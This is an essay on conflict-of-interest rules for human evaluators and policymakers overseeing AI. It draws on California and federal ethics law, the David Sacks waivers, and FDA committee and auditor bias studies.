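California's Political Reform Act, which voters passed in 1974, bars state and local officials from taking part in a decision if it is reasonably foreseeable that the decision will have a material financial effect on them, distinguishable from its effect on the public generally. A council member may vote on a tax that every resident will pay, because it affects her the same way it affects everyone else. But she may not vote on a new park beside her house if it would noticeably raise the value of the house.

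Under California's test, unlike the federal one, an effect must be "material" to create a conflict, so officials do not need a separate exemption when the effect is trivial.

California and the federal government also treat broad decisions differently. Under federal law, a decision that covers a large and diverse group is not a particular matter, so an official may take part even if she would gain more than anyone else. California compares her gain with the effect on the public generally, so its rule can disqualify her. Suppose a state official owns a company that certifies AI systems, and the state is considering a rule that every business must have its AI systems certified. The rule covers the whole economy, but hardly anyone else would gain as she would. California's version seems better for AI policy, where a very broad rule can enrich only a few companies.

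### Ties to a rival product

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write guidelines for treating heart disease, use a rule that falls between a role test and an effect test. Under their 2025 procedures, as Bak-Coleman describes them, a tie to a company counts if the company makes a drug or device that competes with a product in the guideline. A member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects.

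A panel member paid by the maker of one blood thinner would therefore have a conflict when the panel considers a rival blood thinner. It is enough to show that the two drugs compete, which is much easier than estimating how the decision would affect the company's sales. An AI evaluation body could apply the same test by listing which models compete with each other.

Allowing the member to speak is more debatable. Her colleagues keep the benefit of her expertise, and they can discount what she tells them if they know about the tie. US drug regulators treat industry representatives on some advisory panels similarly. In the federal regulations' example, a representative may discuss a company's new lens implant although she works for a competitor and owns its stock, because she has no vote. But a persuasive expert can still influence several colleagues' votes, which also concerned the US Supreme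 Court in *Williams*. A safer version would let the member answer factual questions and leave before the others deliberate.

### The invented case in numbers

The former employee of company A has $400,000 of its shares. Suppose an effect test bars anyone who would gain or lose more than $10,000 from a decision. Suppose also that a finding of "safe" does not change any company's value, that a finding of "unsafe" against A would cut A's value by 5 per cent, and that the same finding against its rival B would raise A's value by 1 per cent as customers switched. These percentages are assumptions, not estimates.

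- (i) A's model: 5 per cent of $400,000 is $20,000, so she may not judge it.
- (ii) B's model: 1 per cent of $400,000 is $4,000, so she may judge it.

The effect test therefore lets her judge B, whereas an industry-wide ban on AI shares would exclude her. It also gives a reason for letting her do so, which a ban covering only shares in the developer under review does not.

The result depends heavily on the percentages. With $400,000 of shares, she reaches the threshold if a decision would move A's value by 2.5 per cent. If B's failure would raise A's value by 3 per cent, she would stand to gain $12,000 and could not judge B either. A colleague with $150,000 of A's shares could judge A's own model, because she would lose only $7,500.

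Federal law could give a different answer on B. The $4,000 gain is below the invented threshold, but the dollar amount doesn't matter under section 208 if the effect is direct and predictable. In one of the regulations' examples, an employee and her spouse own most of a computer company whose competitor is bidding for a government contract. She may help choose the winner because any effect on her company would be "at most indirect and speculative". In a contrasting example, a member of a committee reviewing a new lung cancer drug owns $20,000 of stock in the maker of the only similar drug on the market. Approval would reduce that company's sales, and the member may take part only because the stock is worth less than the exemption's $25,000 limit.

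The difference seems to be how closely the products compete. If A and B were the only two companies selling a kind of model, a finding against B would resemble the second example, and she would need a waiver. If they were two among dozens, the finding would resemble the first. Under the cardiology rule, she could discuss both models but could not vote on either.

### Why the testing standard is harder to classify

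Request (iii), to help write a testing standard for all developers, fits the calculation less well. A finding about one model has two main outcomes to compare, but a standard could take many forms, and it is unclear which alternative to measure it against. A strict standard might lower A's value by 2 per cent through extra testing and raise it by 1 per cent by delaying B. Her net loss would be $4,000, so she could take part. But suppose one clause requires a test that A already passes and B does not, and this clause alone would raise A's value by 3 per cent, earning her $12,000. She could then help to write the standard as a whole but not its most important clause. Somebody would have to estimate the effect of each clause separately, including clauses that nobody has yet proposed.

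Federal law avoids some of this difficulty by classifying the decision first. A standard for AI developers probably counts as a particular matter, since the regulations treat an export rule for makers of portable computers as one. She has far more than $25,000 in one affected company, so she would need a waiver to help write the standard. If it covered every business that uses software, it would probably be too broad to count as a particular matter, and she could take part even if its effect on A were the same.

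The regulations also treat jobs more leniently than shares in this situation. A member of an advisory committee may work on a general rule that affects their employer if the rule affects the employer only as one of a class. In one example, a chemist at a pharmaceutical company developing an AIDS vaccine helps recommend standards for AIDS vaccine trials. This exemption does not cover stock. A current employee of A who owned no shares could therefore join a federal committee on AI testing standards, while a former employee with $400,000 of shares would need a waiver. The current employee seems unlikely to be less tempted. The regulators may simply have judged that committees need people who work in the industry.

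Even the employee would lose the exemption if the standard had a "special or distinct effect" on A. A similar exemption covers officials on leave from a university, but under the regulations it does not apply when their university is one of only two or three likely to win a grant. The same reasoning could apply to a standard for the most advanced AI models, which only a handful of companies can build.

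### Who decides what matters

The most serious objection to any effect test is that someone must decide whether an effect is large or likely enough, and that person is often the one with the conflict. Under the federal regulations, officials must work out for themselves whether an exemption covers them, and should consult an ethics official if they are unsure. This does not help when an official is sure but mistaken. Most officials do not have to file a written statement when they recuse themselves, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether they did.

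If the official applies for a waiver, the person responsible for the appointment decides whether to grant it. That person may have chosen the official and may need the work done, which gives them a reason to find the interest insubstantial. They need to consult the Office of Government Ethics only "when practicable", but must send it a copy of the waiver.

Defenders can point to several checks. Senior officials disclose their holdings every year, and ethics staff at their agency review the reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch*. Waivers must be in writing, and officials who break the law risk criminal punishment. It is hard to know how much the threat of prosecution adds. TRAC, a research centre that tracks federal enforcement, listed two prosecutions for fiscal year 2026 on its page about the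 U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. So few cases could mean that officials obey the law or that nobody finds out when they break it.

A better reply is to take the calculation away from the person and her manager. She would report her holdings, and an ethics officer or an outside body would estimate the effect. Whoever makes the estimate could also publish the assumptions in advance. Using the invented figures above, these could be that a finding moves the developer's value by 5 per cent and a rival's by 1 per cent. The $10,000 threshold would then allow holdings of up to $200,000 in the developer under review and up to $1 million in a rival, and anyone could apply these limits without making a forecast.

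That would solve much of the problem, but it would do so by turning the effect test into a role test whose limits vary with the kind of decision. The federal exemptions moved partly in the same direction, and they show that the result can be complicated. In 1996 some commenters criticised the proposed exemptions as too complex, and the Office rewrote parts in plainer language.

### What the calculation leaves out

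A financial effect test does not cover friendship, loyalty or pride in one's own work. In one federal example, a Food and Drug Administration official would normally help review an artificial limb developed by her husband's employer. He earns a fixed salary, owns no stock and would keep his job whatever the agency decided. The decision would not affect his finances, so Section 208 does not bar her from the review. However, a separate impartiality rule does apply, and it depends on the relationship itself. Federal law therefore adds something close to a role test to its effect test, much as the rules for judges and auditors add general standards to their lists of forbidden ties.

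Agencies can also ban some holdings outright. The office that supervises national banks forbids certain employees to own stock in commercial banks. An employee who breaks this rule by buying $2,000 of bank stock cannot rely on the $15,000 exemption.

Small effects can also add up. The former employee of company A would gain $4,000, which is below the threshold, from a finding against one of B's models. If she made findings against five of B's models in a year, with the same effect each time, she could gain about $20,000. That is as much as she would lose from the single finding against A that she is not allowed to make. A drafter could fix this by having the rule count a person's likely total gains over a year, but this would require more forecasting.

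### When recusals empty a small body

A body that relies on recusal may sometimes have too few members left to decide anything. Suppose a safety panel has five members and needs three to make a decision, and each member independently has a 30 per cent chance of a conflict on any given model. Three or more members would have to stand aside in about 16 per cent of cases, leaving too few to decide. The real figure could be much worse, because conflicts tend to cluster. If three of the five used to work for the same developer and kept their shares in it, the panel could never judge that developer's models.

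A role test handles this better if enough people without ties are available, because it excludes shareholders before they take their seats. If there are too few, it leaves seats empty for every decision rather than only some.

With two substitutes to call on, and the same 30 per cent chance that any member must stand aside, the panel would have too few members available only about 3 per cent of the time. It could also choose members with ties to different companies, so that they rarely have to stand aside together.

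The law sometimes lets a member with a conflict take part as a last resort. In California, an official with a conflict may take part if the decision legally cannot be made without them, but not just to break a tie. Federal waivers for advisory committees can serve the same purpose. For an AI safety panel, an outside substitute would usually be better, because a panel is most likely to need the exception when all its members own shares in the developer, and such a panel should be trusted least to use it.

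## Whether the effects of an AI oversight decision can be foreseen

An effect test requires someone to estimate, before a decision, how it will affect the overseer's finances. The former employee of company A could not judge A's model because a finding of "unsafe" was assumed to cut A's value by 5 per cent, which would lose her $20,000. If the estimate were 2 per cent, she would lose $8,000, which is below the $10,000 threshold, and she could judge the model. Only the estimate differs between the two cases, and two competent analysts could easily disagree by three percentage points.

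### Which assumptions decide the result

The loss is the value of her shares multiplied by the percentage fall, and both numbers are uncertain if A is a private company. The threshold bars her only when the loss is more than $10,000.

| Fall in A's value | Shares worth $200,000 | Shares worth $400,000 | Shares worth $800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $2,000: may judge | $4,000: may judge | $8,000: may judge |
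| 2 per cent | $4,000: may judge | $8,000: may judge | $16,000: barred |
| 5 per cent | $10,000: may judge | $20,000: barred | $40,000: barred |

The calculation also assumed that a finding of "safe" would leave A's value unchanged, which is true only if investors are already sure that the model will pass. Suppose instead that they see a one in three chance of failure, and that A's value would fall by 2 per cent after a failure and rise by 1 per cent after a pass. She could be tempted by the difference between the two outcomes, which is 3 per cent, or $12,000. That is large enough to bar her from judging the model, although the $8,000 fall alone would not be.

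The effect on her also depends on when she can sell her shares. A might lose 5 per cent of its value in the week of the finding and recover most of it after fixing the model. If she could not have sold that week anyway, the temporary fall costs her very little.

Much of this arithmetic is unnecessary under Section 208, the US federal conflict-of-interest law, which applies regardless of the size of the gain or loss. The size can still matter when an official asks for a waiver.

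Forecasts matter most for mid-sized holdings. Someone with $40 million of A's shares would gain or lose $10,000, enough to reach the threshold, if A's value moved by 0.025 per cent, so nobody would need a careful estimate to bar them. Someone with $5,000 of shares would not lose that much even if A went bankrupt.

### Shares without a market price

A private company's shares get a new price only when the company raises money or somebody buys a stake, so the latest price can be years old, while a listed company's shares are priced every trading day. For example, The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025) reports that the investment firm Craft Ventures owned 7.8 per cent of BitGo, a cryptocurrency company that filed to go public in September 2025. The newspaper put the stake at more than $130 million, using BitGo's valuation from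 2023.

A rule that relies on an old share price could wrongly clear the former employee. If A's last funding round valued her shares at $400,000 and A has doubled in value since, a 2 per cent fall would cost her $16,000, not $8,000. A cautious rule could use the highest plausible valuation, although that would exclude more people. The forecast is also hard to check afterwards, because A's value at its next funding round will reflect new products, new customers and the mood of investors as well as the safety finding.

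A stock market listing solves only part of the problem, because some AI developers belong to much larger groups. If AI models account for a tenth of a group's value, a finding that cuts the value of the AI business by 5 per cent lowers the group's share price by about 0.5 per cent. An evaluator would need to hold about $2 million of the group's shares to lose $10,000.

### Rivals, suppliers and investors

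If an evaluator finds B's new model unsafe, some of B's customers may move to A, or customers and regulators may decide that all such models are dangerous, and A's value may fall along with B's. Suppose that a 3 per cent rise and a 3 per cent fall in A's value are equally likely. The average effect is zero, so an effect test that used averages would let the former employee judge B's model, even though she would gain or lose $12,000.

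If she had no idea which would happen, the money would give her no reason to favour either verdict. But she used to work at A and may understand its customers better than the ethics officer who made the estimate. Using the largest plausible effect in either direction would be safer.

The effects on suppliers are even harder to foresee. A company that sells chips to developers A and B loses little from a finding against A if B buys the chips instead, but much more if the finding makes every developer slow down.

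An investor with stakes in several developers may have no reason to favour any of them. Suppose she owns $100,000 of A's shares and $500,000 of B's, and a finding against A would cut A's value by 5 per cent and raise B's by 1 per cent. She would lose $5,000 on A and gain $5,000 on B, yet a ban on shareholders in the developer under review would still exclude her. However, a new rule for all developers that lowered the value of both companies by 2 per cent would cost her $12,000. Owning shares in many developers protects against favouritism between them, but it makes the conflict worse when a policy covers the whole industry.

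### What share prices can tell

Measured market reactions could in principle replace the invented percentages. An analyst would estimate how a developer's shares normally move with the market, subtract that from their movement on the day of a finding, and compare the remainder with the shares' ordinary daily fluctuations. If those fluctuations have a standard deviation of 2 per cent, an estimate from a single finding has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a 2 per cent effect from a 5 per cent one. The analyst would need about seven comparable findings to narrow the margin to 1.5 points. Even that assumes the findings were a surprise and no other important news broke on the same days.

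Market commentary from 2026 falls well short of this. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (2026) argued that a voluntary framework for AI removed a "tail risk" (an unlikely but very costly outcome) for the chip maker Nvidia. It reported that Nvidia's shares had risen 8.2 per cent in a month and that investors were worried about demand for chips, but it did not estimate how much of the rise came from the policy. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that AI-linked shares broadly rose in the week technology executives signed the White House's voluntary safety accord. It attributed the gains to optimism about spending on AI infrastructure, and noted that government bond yields and company news also affected prices.

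Neither report isolates the effect of a government decision or concerns a safety finding about a particular model. The reports would not help an ethics officer choose between 2 per cent and 5 per cent.

### The waivers for David Sacks

The White House had to make this kind of judgement about David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became its adviser on AI and crypto in January 2025. He was able to remain a partner at Craft Ventures, which he had co-founded, because he was a "special government employee", a temporary status with looser ethics rules.

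Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025). He was also selling his holdings in "foundational AI companies and hyperscalers", such as xAI and Meta, according to a White House memo posted in June 2025 and reported by Axios (2025). Hyperscalers are companies that run very large data centres.

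The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he still held directly or through Craft, including 20 in crypto and 449 in companies with ties to AI. The White House issued him two waivers, one for crypto and one for AI, so that he could work on policy for both industries.

Sacks's crypto waiver relied mainly on the size of his holdings. According to Warren, the White House acknowledged that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments. But it reasoned that his private stakes in crypto companies made up less than 3.8 per cent of his investment assets, and so were "not so substantial" as to affect his integrity. Fortune (2025), citing the memo, reported that BitGo accounted for about 2.5 per cent of his assets and Lightning Labs, which develops software for Bitcoin, for about 1.1 per cent.

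Measuring a financial interest as a share of a person's total assets can make an $8,000 loss count for more than a $3.8 million gain. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) describes Sacks as a billionaire. If he has exactly $1 billion, 3.8 per cent of his wealth is $38 million. A policy that raised the value of those stakes by 10 per cent would earn him $3.8 million, or 0.38 per cent of his wealth. If the former employee of company A has $500,000 in total, a loss of $8,000 is 1.6 per cent of her wealth, so by this measure she has more at stake than he does. That may be psychologically accurate, since a billionaire may not care about $3.8 million, but many members of the public would probably find it hard to accept.

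The waiver also covered the kind of decision whose effects are hardest to predict. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes it as applying to "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", meaning policy for the industry rather than decisions about one named company. Warren asked the Office of Government Ethics whether such matters were likely to have a "direct and predictable effect" on Sacks's investments. She also asked for their total value, because the public could not check the percentages without it.

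People still disagreed about the effects after the decisions were made. Sacks supported the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a constant price. BitGo, which works with companies that issue stablecoins, announced that its service "fit perfectly" with the new rules. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, told the Times that the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo. Both statements could be true, because a law can help a whole industry without singling out any company.

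The chain of effects was longer for AI chips. Sacks negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. Analysts estimated that Nvidia could make as much as $200 billion from the sales. The Times argued that spreading Nvidia's technology would expand the AI industry and so help the AI companies in which Sacks had invested. Hoffman replied that none of Sacks's holdings benefited from the deal. Section 208 does not cover such long, speculative chains, so an official could get richer from a policy without having had a conflict under the statute.

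### How critics and the White House argued

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis. In *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, the campaign group Public Citizen called on Sacks to resign. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who opposed Sacks's policies, told NPR that his "bigger problem" was with Sacks's judgement. A conflict-of-interest rule would not address Bannon's complaint, since an adviser with no investments could have given the same advice.

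Sacks replied that the job had cost him money and that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth". That may well be true, but whether he had a conflict depends on what he could gain from the investments he kept. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. The crypto waiver, as Warren quotes it, recorded only that the White House had consulted the Office, and described the decision as "within the sound discretion of the agency", which here was the White House itself.

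The White House said that Sacks had sold, or begun to sell, over 99 per cent of his holdings in companies that "could potentially raise a conflict of interest concern". This is compatible with the Times' count of 449 remaining AI investments, because the percentage depends on which companies are counted as potentially raising a concern. The AI waiver labelled only 11 of the 449 as "A.I. Interests" and classed the other 438 as software or hardware companies. It listed Palantir, one of the 438, as "software as a service", although the company advertises "A.I.-Powered Automation for Every Decision".

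The White House also argued that many of the software companies did not use AI in their core business "in any material way", but conceded that many were likely to in future. This concession weakens the waiver considerably, because Sacks was shaping policy that would last for years and a start-up's value depends mostly on what investors expect it to become.

### From Sacks to Clayton

Sacks left the post in March 2026, saying that his time as a special government employee had ended, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. Special government employees may work no more than 130 days in any 12-month period. Six months before he left, eight members of Congress had asked him whether he was already over that limit. In their letter, which Senator Warren's office (2025) published, they argued that the looser ethics rules for these employees make sense only for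 people who serve briefly.

He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of outside experts. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) reported in October that Sacks was still advising the president on AI, as was Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Craft had sold its entire stake in BitGo by July 2026 but still had investments in the defence company Anduril and the AI coding company Replit, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

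Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the informal title of AI czar in October 2026 as head of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. Clayton is a lawyer with no background in the technology industry, so he lacks the most obvious ties. But he used to chair the board of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes. Apollo has put up billions of dollars to finance AI and digital infrastructure, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét*.

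The Korea Times' report on the appointment does not mention Clayton's investments or any ethics terms. His past post at Apollo is not evidence that he still has money in it. But an official who owned Apollo shares would be hard to classify, because Apollo builds no AI models but could lose money if the government slowed data centre construction.

In another ethics agreement, on the Office of Government Ethics website, an official promises not to take part in matters involving specific parties whenever "I determine" that a reasonable person would question the official's impartiality. This leaves the decision with the person who has the conflict. A more useful clause requires the managers of the official's investment accounts to get approval before buying most assets other than cash and broad funds. This keeps the holdings from changing without the official's knowledge, which matters when a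 waiver is based on what someone owned on a particular date.

### Replacing estimates with categories

Defenders of effect tests can reply that these tests don't require a precise forecast. A rule could assume that any decision about advanced AI affects the value of any company that develops the most advanced models, and bar anyone who owns shares in such a company. An ethics officer would need only a list of those companies to apply this rule.

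The White House partly took this approach when it had Sacks sell his investments in "foundational AI companies and hyperscalers". Hoffman told the Times that the Office of Government Ethics had decided Sacks should sell investments in certain types of AI companies but not others.

A rule based on categories avoids much of the uncertainty, because it does not depend on whether a finding would lower A's value by 2 or 5 per cent, or on how old A's last valuation is. But the rule would keep the former employee out of all three decisions, just as a ban on owning shares in any AI developer does, and that ban is a role test.

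The rule could keep part of the effect test by also sorting decisions into categories. Shares in a frontier developer could bar someone from all three kinds of work, while shares in a chip maker could bar them only from work on industry-wide rules. Shares in an ordinary software company that uses AI might only need to be disclosed. The drafter would make one forecast for each combination of holding and decision, which seems better than asking an official for a percentage that nobody can check.

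The disagreement is then about the boundaries between categories. In Sacks's case, labels such as "software as a service" determined how 438 companies were treated, 41 of which had "AI" in their names, according to the Times. To reduce this problem, a drafter could define each category by what a company sells or builds, and review the list every few months as companies change.

It also matters who assigns the labels. The White House issued the waivers for an adviser it had chosen. An outside body that wrote the categories before an adviser was chosen would have less reason to tailor them to that person.

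## Which ties change judgement, and whether disclosure helps

An outside body that sorts holdings into categories has to know which holdings are likely to change a person's judgement. Most research on this comes from medicine and accounting. Some researchers have compared how experts with and without ties to drug companies vote on the same drug, and others have run experiments with auditors and paid volunteers.

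### Votes on drug advisory committees

The FDA, the US drug regulator, often asks a committee of outside experts whether to approve a drug. These committees are useful to researchers because people with and without financial ties vote on the same question, and the transcripts are public. The votes are only advice, but the FDA acted in line with them in most cases from 2010 to 2021, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*.

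*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict, most often consulting work or an investment. Committee members stood aside only about 1 per cent of the time.

Seventy-six of the meetings had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. The researchers removed the votes of everyone with a conflict and counted again. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but the outcome never changed.

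The study is weaker evidence for the FDA's rules than the agency's supporters claimed. They praised it as proof that the rules were working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. But removing a few votes from a unanimous committee cannot change its decision, and only 23 of the 76 meetings had both a divided vote and a voter with a conflict.

A 2005 meeting outside the sample went differently. The committee was considering the risks of three COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers. People who had received consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for people without conflicts. Without the votes of those who had received fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

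*Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) extended the analysis for the FDA to 172 meetings from 2001 to early 2008. At 139 of these, someone had disclosed a conflict. Excluding those people would have changed seven outcomes, or about 5 per cent. Four would have become ties, two ties would have been broken, and only one decision would have reversed, a 9–6 vote in favour of FluMist, a flu vaccine, for use in young children.

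In a smaller example, an FDA panel reviewed three cancer immunotherapies. Members with conflict-of-interest waivers voted to keep the disputed uses on the market more than three-quarters of the time, compared with two-thirds of the time for members without conflicts. One of the six decisions would have been different without the members who had waivers, according to Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*.

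These counts may reassure someone who runs a large committee, where colleagues can outvote a biased member. They are less reassuring for AI safety, because nobody can outvote an evaluator who works alone. For her, the important question is whether a tie changes an individual's judgement.

### Ties to a competitor

Lurie and colleagues also compared individual votes and found, oddly, that voters with ties to a competitor were 20 per cent more likely than colleagues without such ties to support the drug under review. They cast 36 votes for the drugs, but would have cast about 29.5 if they had voted like those colleagues. Voters with ties to the drug's own maker seemed slightly less likely to support it, but only 11 meetings could be used for this comparison, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

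The FDA argued that the researchers should have judged each vote by its effect on the voter's own interest. A member with ties to a rival, for example, would serve that interest by voting against the drug. By this measure, which follows the same reasoning as an effect test, members tended to vote against their financial interests. Ackerley and colleagues found a similar pattern in the larger sample, but it was statistically significant in only one of their two analyses of individual votes.

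One explanation Lurie and colleagues offered is that a tie to any drug company may signal a favourable attitude to the industry. An effect test checks for hostility to a rival's product, so it would miss leniency towards all companies' products. An industry-wide role test would catch it. But if the attitude came before the consulting work, giving up the work would not change the person's votes.

Another explanation is that the FDA had already screened out the people with the worst ties to the drug's maker. Its procedures automatically excluded anyone who had invested more than $100,000 in an affected company, or whose investments exceeded 15 per cent of their net worth. That rule would have barred the former employee of company A, with her $400,000 of its shares, from judging A's product. The voting studies therefore provide little evidence about people with stakes as large as hers.

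### One company or several

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. It separated members with ties only to the drug's maker (the sponsor) from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors.

The odds of voting in the sponsor's favour (the chance of a vote in favour divided by the chance of a vote against) were 1.49 times as high for members tied only to the sponsor as for members without ties. At that ratio, if 60 per cent of members without ties would support a drug, about 69 per cent of members tied only to the sponsor would. For members tied to both the sponsor and its competitors, the odds were 1.16 times as high as for members without ties, a difference that could be due to chance.

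The odds ratio was 4.97 for members who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor. In the same example, their support would rise from 60 to about 88 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because the largest of several estimates tends to be inflated by chance. The press release, Milbank's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), adds that owning part of the sponsor or giving paid talks for it alone was also associated with higher odds of a favourable vote. Members who received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors had lower odds than members with no ties.

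For a role test, this supports a ban on owning shares in the developer under review or sitting on its advisory board. It counts against a rule that simply adds up ties, which would rate someone who advises developers A, B and C as a greater risk than someone who advises only A, although the votes suggest the opposite. The study also gives little support to an industry-wide ban, since members with ties only to competitors showed no detectable bias.

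The results fit an effect test in that a person with money from both sides has less to gain by favouring either, like the invented investor whose loss on A's shares equalled her gain on B's. But an effect test also predicts that someone tied only to a rival will be too harsh. None of the three studies found this, so they give no reason to think that the former employee would fail B's model because she stood to gain $4,000.

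Pham-Kanter's results do not prove that the ties caused the votes. A company may invite experts onto its advisory board because they already think well of its drug. An expert who works for several companies may simply be well known in the field and hard to impress. A ban on the ties would still keep out some people likely to favour the sponsor, but making those people resign from the company's board might not change their minds.

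### What exclusion can cost

The answer also depends on what counts as a tie. Using the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) found a weak but consistent link between conflicts and votes for approval. With a broader measure, it found that members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval.

The same study examined a law that effectively excluded members with conflicts. After the law took effect, committee members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval increased. Other things may have changed at the same time, but the result is some evidence against the idea that strict exclusion makes a committee tougher on industry. Less experienced members may be less able to spot flaws in a company's evidence.

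An earlier version, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, found stronger evidence that expertise and ties to advocacy groups affected members' votes than that members voted in their financial interests. This gives some support for taking ideological ties seriously, although an expert may join an advocacy group because of what she has learned about the drugs.

Lurie and colleagues were more optimistic that the FDA could assemble qualified committees largely free of conflicts if it made the effort, because seven of the 16 committees kept the share of participants with a conflict at or below 20 per cent. The share ranged from 10 per cent on the committee for reproductive health drugs to 51 per cent on the one for anaesthetics. AI evaluation is a younger field, and many of its experts have worked for the same few companies, so its rate of conflicts may be closer to that of the anaesthetics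 committee.

### Bias that people do not notice

Votes cannot show whether committee members realised that their ties affected them. In *Williams*, the US Supreme Court assumed that people find bias hard to discern in themselves. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested a similar idea in three experiments.

In the first study, 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms read five difficult accounting cases, and nine later withdrew their answers. Half were told that the company in each case had hired them as its external auditor. The others were told they worked for an outside investor considering investing in the company. Everyone saw the same accounts. The auditors assigned to the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, and those assigned to the investor 21 per cent. If the role made no difference, a gap this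 large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

The auditors owned no shares in these companies and had nothing to gain from their answers. Imagining that the company had hired them was apparently enough to bias them. Neither a ban on shareholdings nor a financial effect test would have caught this bias.

The bias might be smaller in a routine audit than in this experiment, because the researchers chose cases where the accounting rules gave no definite answer. It might be larger in an ordinary firm with a real client to please, because these auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias".

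The researchers also had some auditors give their own valuation before ruling on the company's, and others give it afterwards. The order made no detectable difference. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that AI evaluators could avoid bias by writing down their own view before considering the developer's, though it may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

The second experiment used 112 paid volunteers in groups of four. Two played the buyer and seller of a company, and the other two acted as their agents. Each agent first gave a public assessment of the company's value, and then a private one that only the experimenters would see. The experimenters told agents to make the private assessment as impartial as they could, and paid them an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million.

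An agent who had knowingly exaggerated in public could have corrected the figure in private and earned the $3 bonus. But the private assessments still favoured the side the agent had represented, and in the third experiment, acting as an advocate also biased later judgements. Moore and colleagues concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments. The bonus was small, but a larger one would help only if people could tell which way they were biased.

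Some of the same researchers had earlier used the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest can compromise professionals without their noticing (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*).

These results are a reason to distrust any rule that lets an overseer decide whether an interest would affect her, such as the ethics agreement that applies only when "I determine" that there is a problem.

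### Whether disclosure helps

If people cannot correct their own bias, disclosure may help those who rely on them correct for it. An evaluator would disclose her shares, and readers would give her findings less weight. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure is part of virtually every policy on conflicts of interest.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. Their participants estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. People who knew that their adviser wanted a high estimate generally did not discount the advice enough, and advisers could exaggerate more when they had to disclose their interest.

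Suppose, with invented figures, that a jar holds $20 and an adviser suggests $24 without disclosing his interest. A listener who believes him will guess $4 too high. If he instead discloses his interest and suggests $28, and she subtracts $2 to be safe, her guess will be $26, which is $6 too high.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested two reasons why advisers might do this. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser overstates his advice because he expects listeners to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which he feels that a warning has made it fair to give biased advice.

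Later work has qualified these findings. Koch and Schmidt found in laboratory experiments that disclosure reduced bias when listeners received feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found that disclosure helped when listeners could punish bad advice. Sah argued that disclosure can reduce bias among doctors, whose professional norms put patients first. Sceptics reply that the disclosures in these experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose.

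AI evaluators meet some of these conditions. They care about their reputations, and other experts may test the same model later. But feedback can be slow, because a model that an evaluator wrongly passes may cause no visible harm for years. The public also cannot easily punish a bad evaluation, especially if the details are confidential.

The coin experiments are also a poor guide to disclosure inside an organisation. The listeners could only discount the advice, but a manager who learns that an evaluator owns shares can give the work to someone else. The experiments are therefore a reason to doubt that disclosure is enough on its own, not to let overseers keep their interests secret.

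Even inside an organisation, disclosure may change little unless a rule specifies what should follow. In January 2002, the FDA began asking for more detail about conflicts at meetings on specific products. Lurie and colleagues found that committee members and voting consultants then disclosed nearly all the required details, but the new policy had little effect on how often people stood aside. The policy required them to disclose whether a conflict involved a competitor, but not to name the company, and the share of conflicts with a named competitor fell from 54 per cent to 1 per cent.

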